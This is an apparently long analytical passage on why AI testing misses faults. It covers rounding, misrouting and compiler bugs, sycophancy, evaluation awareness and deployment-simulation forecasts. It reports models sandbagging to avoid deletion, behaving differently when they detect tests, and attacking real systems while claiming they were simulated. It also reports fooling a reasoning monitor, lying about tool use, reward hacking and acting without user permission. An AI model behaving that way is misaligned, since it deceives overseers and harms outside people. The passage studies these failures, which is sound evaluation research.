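In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code, its programming agent, less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

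Anthropic ran the test that exposed this fault within days of the release, so the test was clearly feasible. Running the original tests for more weeks would probably not have helped, because they did not include the tasks that showed the drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions.

Some inputs do not exist when testers do their work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Testers can sample last month's conversations, but they can only guess what people will ask after finding a new use for the product, and how often they will ask it.

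### Rare faults and very large numbers of users

A fault that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it causes about a thousand failures in a billion uses after release.

A fault at Anthropic varied widely in frequency from place to place. In August 2025, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16% for an hour. On Vertex AI, a Google service that also offers Claude, the share stayed below 0.0004%.

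About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if the share of misrouted messages had stayed at 0.8% and each message had carried an independent risk, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But bad answers came in clusters, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made their reports hard to reconcile.

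When 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, 375 messages sent through the live service would have had about a 95% chance of including a misrouted one, by the rule of three. The tester would also have had to notice it, and Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the model solved 80% of tasks on the right server and 60% on the wrong one, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need to run about 1.4 million tasks on each version to have a 95% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 3,600 tasks on each version would be enough.

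A feasible test could therefore have caught the fault at its worst, but probably not in its first three weeks. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. On Vertex AI, a tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests to be likely to encounter one misrouted message, so no realistic test of answer quality would have worked there. Such a rare fault can still affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them sent one message a week, a fault that affected four messages in a million would affect 2,000 messages a week.

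### State that builds up over time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The missile hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

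The computer counted the time since its last restart in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert this count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), just as one third is in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only the first part of it. GAO's figures imply that the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so after h hours the error in seconds was

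36,000h × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034h

After 100 hours, the timing error comes to about a third of a second. The computer used the time to calculate the range gate, the area of sky where the radar should look next for the missile. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so even a small error moved the gate a long way.

| Hours since restart | Error in time | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
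| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 72 | 0.2472 seconds | 494 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot system's range gate had shifted so far that it could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

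Testers could have caught this fault by running a Patriot for a day and then testing it against a simulated Scud, or by setting the counter forward instead of waiting. But the designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for only a few hours in one place. The Army's Patriot Project Office reported an endurance test only after the accident.

The office received a warning on 11 February, in Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which the system loses its target, after 20 hours. Officials did not make that calculation because they assumed that other crews never ran the system for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer took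 at most 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A much less serious fault in Claude Code also depended on elapsed time. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

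A tester could have caught this bug by starting a session, setting the clock forward by an hour and sending several more messages. A single message would not have been enough, since the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning at that point. The tester would also have needed the right version of the program. An unrelated change to the display of the agent's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

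The contents of a self-modifying agent's memory after a thousand tasks depend on what those tasks were. Testers can simulate a later date by setting a clock forward, but to reproduce the memory they would have to simulate all thousand tasks, and the result would apply only to that simulated history.

### A different environment

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It was carrying four science satellites worth more than $500 million, according to Furniss, writing for FlightGlobal. The rocket's guidance units, which measured its position and movement, used almost the same software as those on the older Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the sequence of events:

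1. A routine for aligning the guidance units before launch kept running after lift-off. It served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, the extra time allowed crews to resume an interrupted countdown quickly.
2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
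3. The active guidance unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

Engineers had identified seven numbers that might cause this kind of error and protected the conversions of four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those values could not become too large. Nobody appears to have checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the specification for the guidance units, so the units could meet the specification and still be unfit for the rocket.

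No laboratory could reproduce the accelerations of a launch, so a fully realistic test would have required a flight. But testers could have fed the guidance units simulated signals based on Ariane 5's flight path, and the board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include real guidance units in its simulations of the complete flight, until it decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins. Such stand-ins imitate what a component is supposed to do, so they seldom reproduce its faults.

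The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the arguments for this decision as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests of the units and on their record with Ariane 4. John Creland, who managed the satellite project, told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test of the reused equipment. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board advised testing the complete system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

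Two more of Anthropic's faults in 2025 depended on the machines that ran Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. On 25 August it introduced a faulty setting on the servers that use one of them, Google's TPUs. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and later added an automatic check for unexpected characters. That check would have been easy to run before the change, but only a test on the affected servers could have caught the fault.

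The other fault was in the compiler that Anthropic used for the TPUs. Claude chooses each word from those it calculates are most likely to come next. To find these words quickly, the servers used an approximate search, but the compiler sometimes translated the code for this search incorrectly. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide this fault. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and some searches began to return completely wrong results.

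The compiler fault appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran just before or after the search, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Testers who suspected the search could have compared its results with those of an exact search on TPUs, under realistic loads. Ordinary tests of the whole model were much less likely to expose the fault. Even after an extensive investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution.

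Testing can also be a relevant difference between an AI model's environment before and after release, because some models detect when they are probably being tested.

### Harms that no test measured

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

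Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might try to cause. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

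By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used user approval as its oracle, and flattery can win approval. A larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the trial partly relied on the kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the sycophancy.

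Testers could have checked for sycophancy directly, for example by presenting the same bad business plan once as their own and once as a stranger's, then comparing the model's opinions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company began adding one after the withdrawal. Testing how people are affected by relying on a flattering chatbot for a year would be much harder, because the only direct way is to follow them for that year.

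A less harmful habit spread through several generations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about such creatures. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

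The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with that personality. Few testers would think to test for goblins, but they could have given the old and new models the same prompts and listed the words whose frequency had changed most. Somebody would still have had to decide which changes mattered, and might have dismissed this one because a single mention of a goblin looks harmless.

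In other cases, tests detect a loss but people misjudge its importance. In March 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code reason less by default. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company expected users to accept the trade-off. Instead, users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model, and promised that deception could block future releases. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks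 without asking the user's permission.

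## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

If a system can tell that it is being tested, a clean test record may show only how it behaves in tests. Using test results to predict behaviour in real use assumes that the system would behave the same way in both. This assumption fails whenever something about the test changes what the system does, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

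### Passing a test by detecting it

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an example from Avida, a simulated world where short self-copying programs mutate and compete. Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

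Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Copying rates still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing its one test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

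An Avida organism is a short list of instructions and cannot intend to cheat. Ofria's rule deleted the fast mutants whose speed showed in the test and kept those whose speed did not. A self-modifying agent that keeps only the edits that pass a fixed set of tests undergoes the same kind of selection.

People at Volkswagen did intend to deceive, but their software used only a few sensor readings to do it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software relied on the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time. The cars applied their full emission controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the discrepancy. Researchers at West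 Virginia University had found it by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Srivastava's bound for random tests also covers this case. The trigger is the absence of a test, so no test can contain it, and running more tests does not help.

### How researchers measure recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, distinguish two suspicions. A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, so that its actions have no real effects. This could make it more reckless. Or it may suspect an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, and this could make it more careful.

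The simplest measure is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and count how often it mentions a possible test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, did this with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, deployed in June 2026, did so in only 2% of runs on simulated cybersecurity tasks that Järviniemi and colleagues used. Some tests contain more clues that they are tests than others do, so the difference between these figures is not due only to the models.

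Counting a model's statements that it is being tested misses any awareness it does not write down. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A tester who relied on statements alone would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, when Opus 4.6 was slightly better at recognising tests. The count can also overstate awareness, because a model may mention that it could be in a test without thinking this likely.

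Testers can instead ask the model what a task was for. When Järviniemi and colleagues put an open-ended question to Mythos 5 after the cybersecurity tasks, 45% of its answers identified them as an alignment evaluation. But a question may prompt a thought that the model did not have while it was working. The answers also depend on the wording. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if the question included a promise that no operator would read the answer. Testers also need to ask the same questions about real tasks, because a model that called every conversation a test would identify every test correctly without being able to tell tests from real use.

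Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can search it for signs that the model recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that such methods found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases in Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. These methods can produce misleading results, and an internal representation of "test" may not affect the model's behaviour.

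Anthropic has tried to address the last problem by scoring whether internal signs of test awareness connect to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than counting mentions, which may partly explain why 43% is so much lower than UK AISI's 96% for the same model. As cheema objects, the measure still does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

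### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. Let a be its failure rate when it suspects a test and u its failure rate when it does not. Let q be the share of tests in which it has this suspicion, and r the share of real tasks. The failure rate in use then exceeds the failure rate in tests by

(q − r)(u − a)

The difference is zero if the model cannot tell tests from real use, so that q = r, or if suspecting a test does not change its behaviour, so that u = a. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, perhaps because it concludes that nothing is real, the difference is negative and the tests make it look more dangerous than it is.

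To estimate u − a, researchers must change only the suspicion. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3, an OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning. They counted covert actions, in which the model hides something from the people it works for. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested. In the reverse experiment, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test recognition in two Claude models and also found some increase in misbehaviour.

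Models can respond very differently to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Telling the model, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. These results are tentative because peralice used only one task, chosen for having been the most revealing in earlier work.

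Suppose, for illustration, that each model suspected it was being tested in 96% of tests and 1% of real tasks, and that this suspicion had the same effect as the added line. The model like Fable 5.2 would fail 8% of its tests and 34% of its real tasks, while the model like Fable 5.1 would fail 53% and 57%. The model like Fable 5.1 would be worse, but its test results would be a much better guide to its behaviour in use.

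A system that recognises a test can also score below its ability. O'Brien describes an experiment in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note stating that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer who saw only the submitted answers would have underestimated what the model could do.

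### When models treated the real world as a simulation

In several incidents in 2026, the mistake went the other way. Anthropic was using capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems:

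- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that this was wrong, but in most reruns it carried on.
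- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases it disclosed mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after showing the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the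 model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

This bias also misled a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and did not flag the attack. A test oracle that relies on a model's own account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes.

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had connected its models to the internet on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's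 incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. That combination triggered the misbehaviour, and both sets of incidents accidentally involved something close to it.

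### Changing what the model knows

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its target was simulated, then correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the July run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the live internet. Another AI model supplied the responses to Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

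With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.) That result is consistent with a true rate as low as 89%, but not with a large deterrent effect. When the researchers stopped and asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than the clarifications, though the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

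Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

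Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incident. It strengthened the signs that the situation was real at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI attack. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the server was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated route instead.

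The results of the two investigations seem to conflict on whether a plain statement of fact can stop the model, but differences in design may explain this. Anthropic put its statement immediately before the model's next step, when the model had not yet done anything harmful. UK AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that still listed the attack on the maintainer among the next steps. Another Anthropic result suggests that position matters a great deal. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time once the model had taken three more turns.

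The model's answers did not match its actions, which is worrying for a tester. Someone who interviewed Mythos 5 about the maintainer would have concluded that it understood the situation and would leave a real person alone. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch in five other models, though for some of them it shrank or disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

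### Two ways to misread a result

The same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges with clearly stated limits to test whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside those limits, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
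|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero here, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. It might attack in a setting where attacking is easier, so its score is less reassuring than the same score for Opus 5.5.

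The Opus 5.5 result has a different weakness. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but were much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had improved, had become better at recognising this kind of test, or both. The Fable 5.2 experiment shows that such suspicion can change behaviour a lot, but nobody has measured its effect in these challenges.

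If a model held back only when it suspected a test, far fewer tests would be informative than were run. If it suspected a test in 96% of cases, only about 120 of 3,000 clean tests would be informative. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%, and even that assumes that the 120 tests resemble real use.

Bad results can also mislead, because a system that recognises a test may behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have left a real maintainer alone. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about its own replication of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30%, but Anthropic notes that they did so only after correctly stating that the environment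 was simulated.

This excuse is weaker than it looks. The challenges set limits that applied whether or not the targets were real, and GPT-6 Astra broke them. In the replays, evidence that the situation was real often failed to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real is still dangerous if it can be wrong about that, as the models in Anthropic's incidents were. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If that rate held for each task, the model would consider that its surroundings might be fake in about 7,600 of every million real tasks.

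A failure in a test should therefore count as evidence of a fault even when the model states that it is in a simulation, while a pass should count for less when the model suspects that someone is judging its conduct. More realistic tests would help with both problems, but the July incident shows the risk of using the real internet to achieve this. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. Building tests from records of real traffic is one way to recover some realism safely.

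## How much can better behavioural tests recover?

Better tests can detect many faults that appear at least a few times in 100,000 ordinary uses. OpenAI has forecast many failure rates of that size fairly well by replaying old conversations with a new model before release. Statistical extrapolation can estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only if some sign of them appears in the tests. Both methods work less well when a system changes after every task or enters a setting with no record of past use.

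### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, takes its test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
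3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, fix the instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides whether a reply counts as misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

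Because the replayed conversations come from real use, the model is also unlikely to classify them as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues studied four versions of the model behind ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The table gives six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

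| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful to a developer, who would want to know before release about changes such as the threefold rise in lying about tools. The last three forecasts were wrong even about the direction of the change.

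### How good were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories in each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or about 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

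Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. There were only 13 such cases, and the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had drawn no bad replies from any version and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still did better, getting nine out of ten right compared with the prompts' seven. It also didn't require anyone to write a separate set of prompts for each danger.

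The simulation did not clearly predict GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only three of the other nine. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much, so when the simulation predicts a large change, the developer has to decide whether the model has really changed or the simulation is wrong.

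The GPT-5.4 forecasts are better evidence than the others, which Williams and colleagues made retrospectively. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new ones before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### The calculator-hacking error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it were searching for information. Asked for 17% of 2,340, for example, the model would do the calculation in its browser and present this as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training in a way its developers did not intend. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so their method would have revealed it before any user encountered it.

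For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They then compared this replay with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of changes in what users were asking. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

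Williams and colleagues suspect that the error for calculator hacking arose because they had generated the replies with different software from that which serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. An unrealistic simulated tool could also have contributed, since calculator hacking involves a browser. Williams and colleagues have not shown how much of the error came from each.

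Tools are a harder problem in the long run. An agent that writes code may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A better judge or the model under test might still notice differences.

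### What a sample of 700,000 leaves unseen

Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They treat this as evidence that no new kind occurred at a rate of 0.00286% (about 1 in 35,000) or more.

The figure is based on the assumption that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear an average of 20 times in 700,000 conversations and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the total chance of missing one is at most 5%. If the audit could detect a new behaviour from a single case, the rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower.

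The only evidence for the assumption is the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. Finding such a frequent behaviour does not show that the audit would notice ten scattered examples of something subtler. The graders are also fallible oracles, because they read a model's written reasoning to decide whether it knowingly stated something false, and could miss a lie that the model had not reasoned about in words.

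Even if the audit works as assumed, a fault just below the threshold would cause about 14,000 failures in 500 million messages. Measuring a known behaviour takes fewer examples than discovering a new one, but OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

Testers can detect rarer failures by sampling unevenly. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern medicines, and that a fault spoils one in 10,000 of those. That is one conversation in a million overall, so a random sample of a million would contain one case on average. If the tester instead drew half the sample from conversations about medicines, the sample would contain about 50 cases, and simple reweighting would recover the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. It depends on the tester correctly guessing which kinds of conversation the fault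 affects.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Testing the request once will almost certainly produce a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability p that each request produces the harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating p from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

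Most requests have a tiny p, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. Let p(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln p(n) = A / n^d

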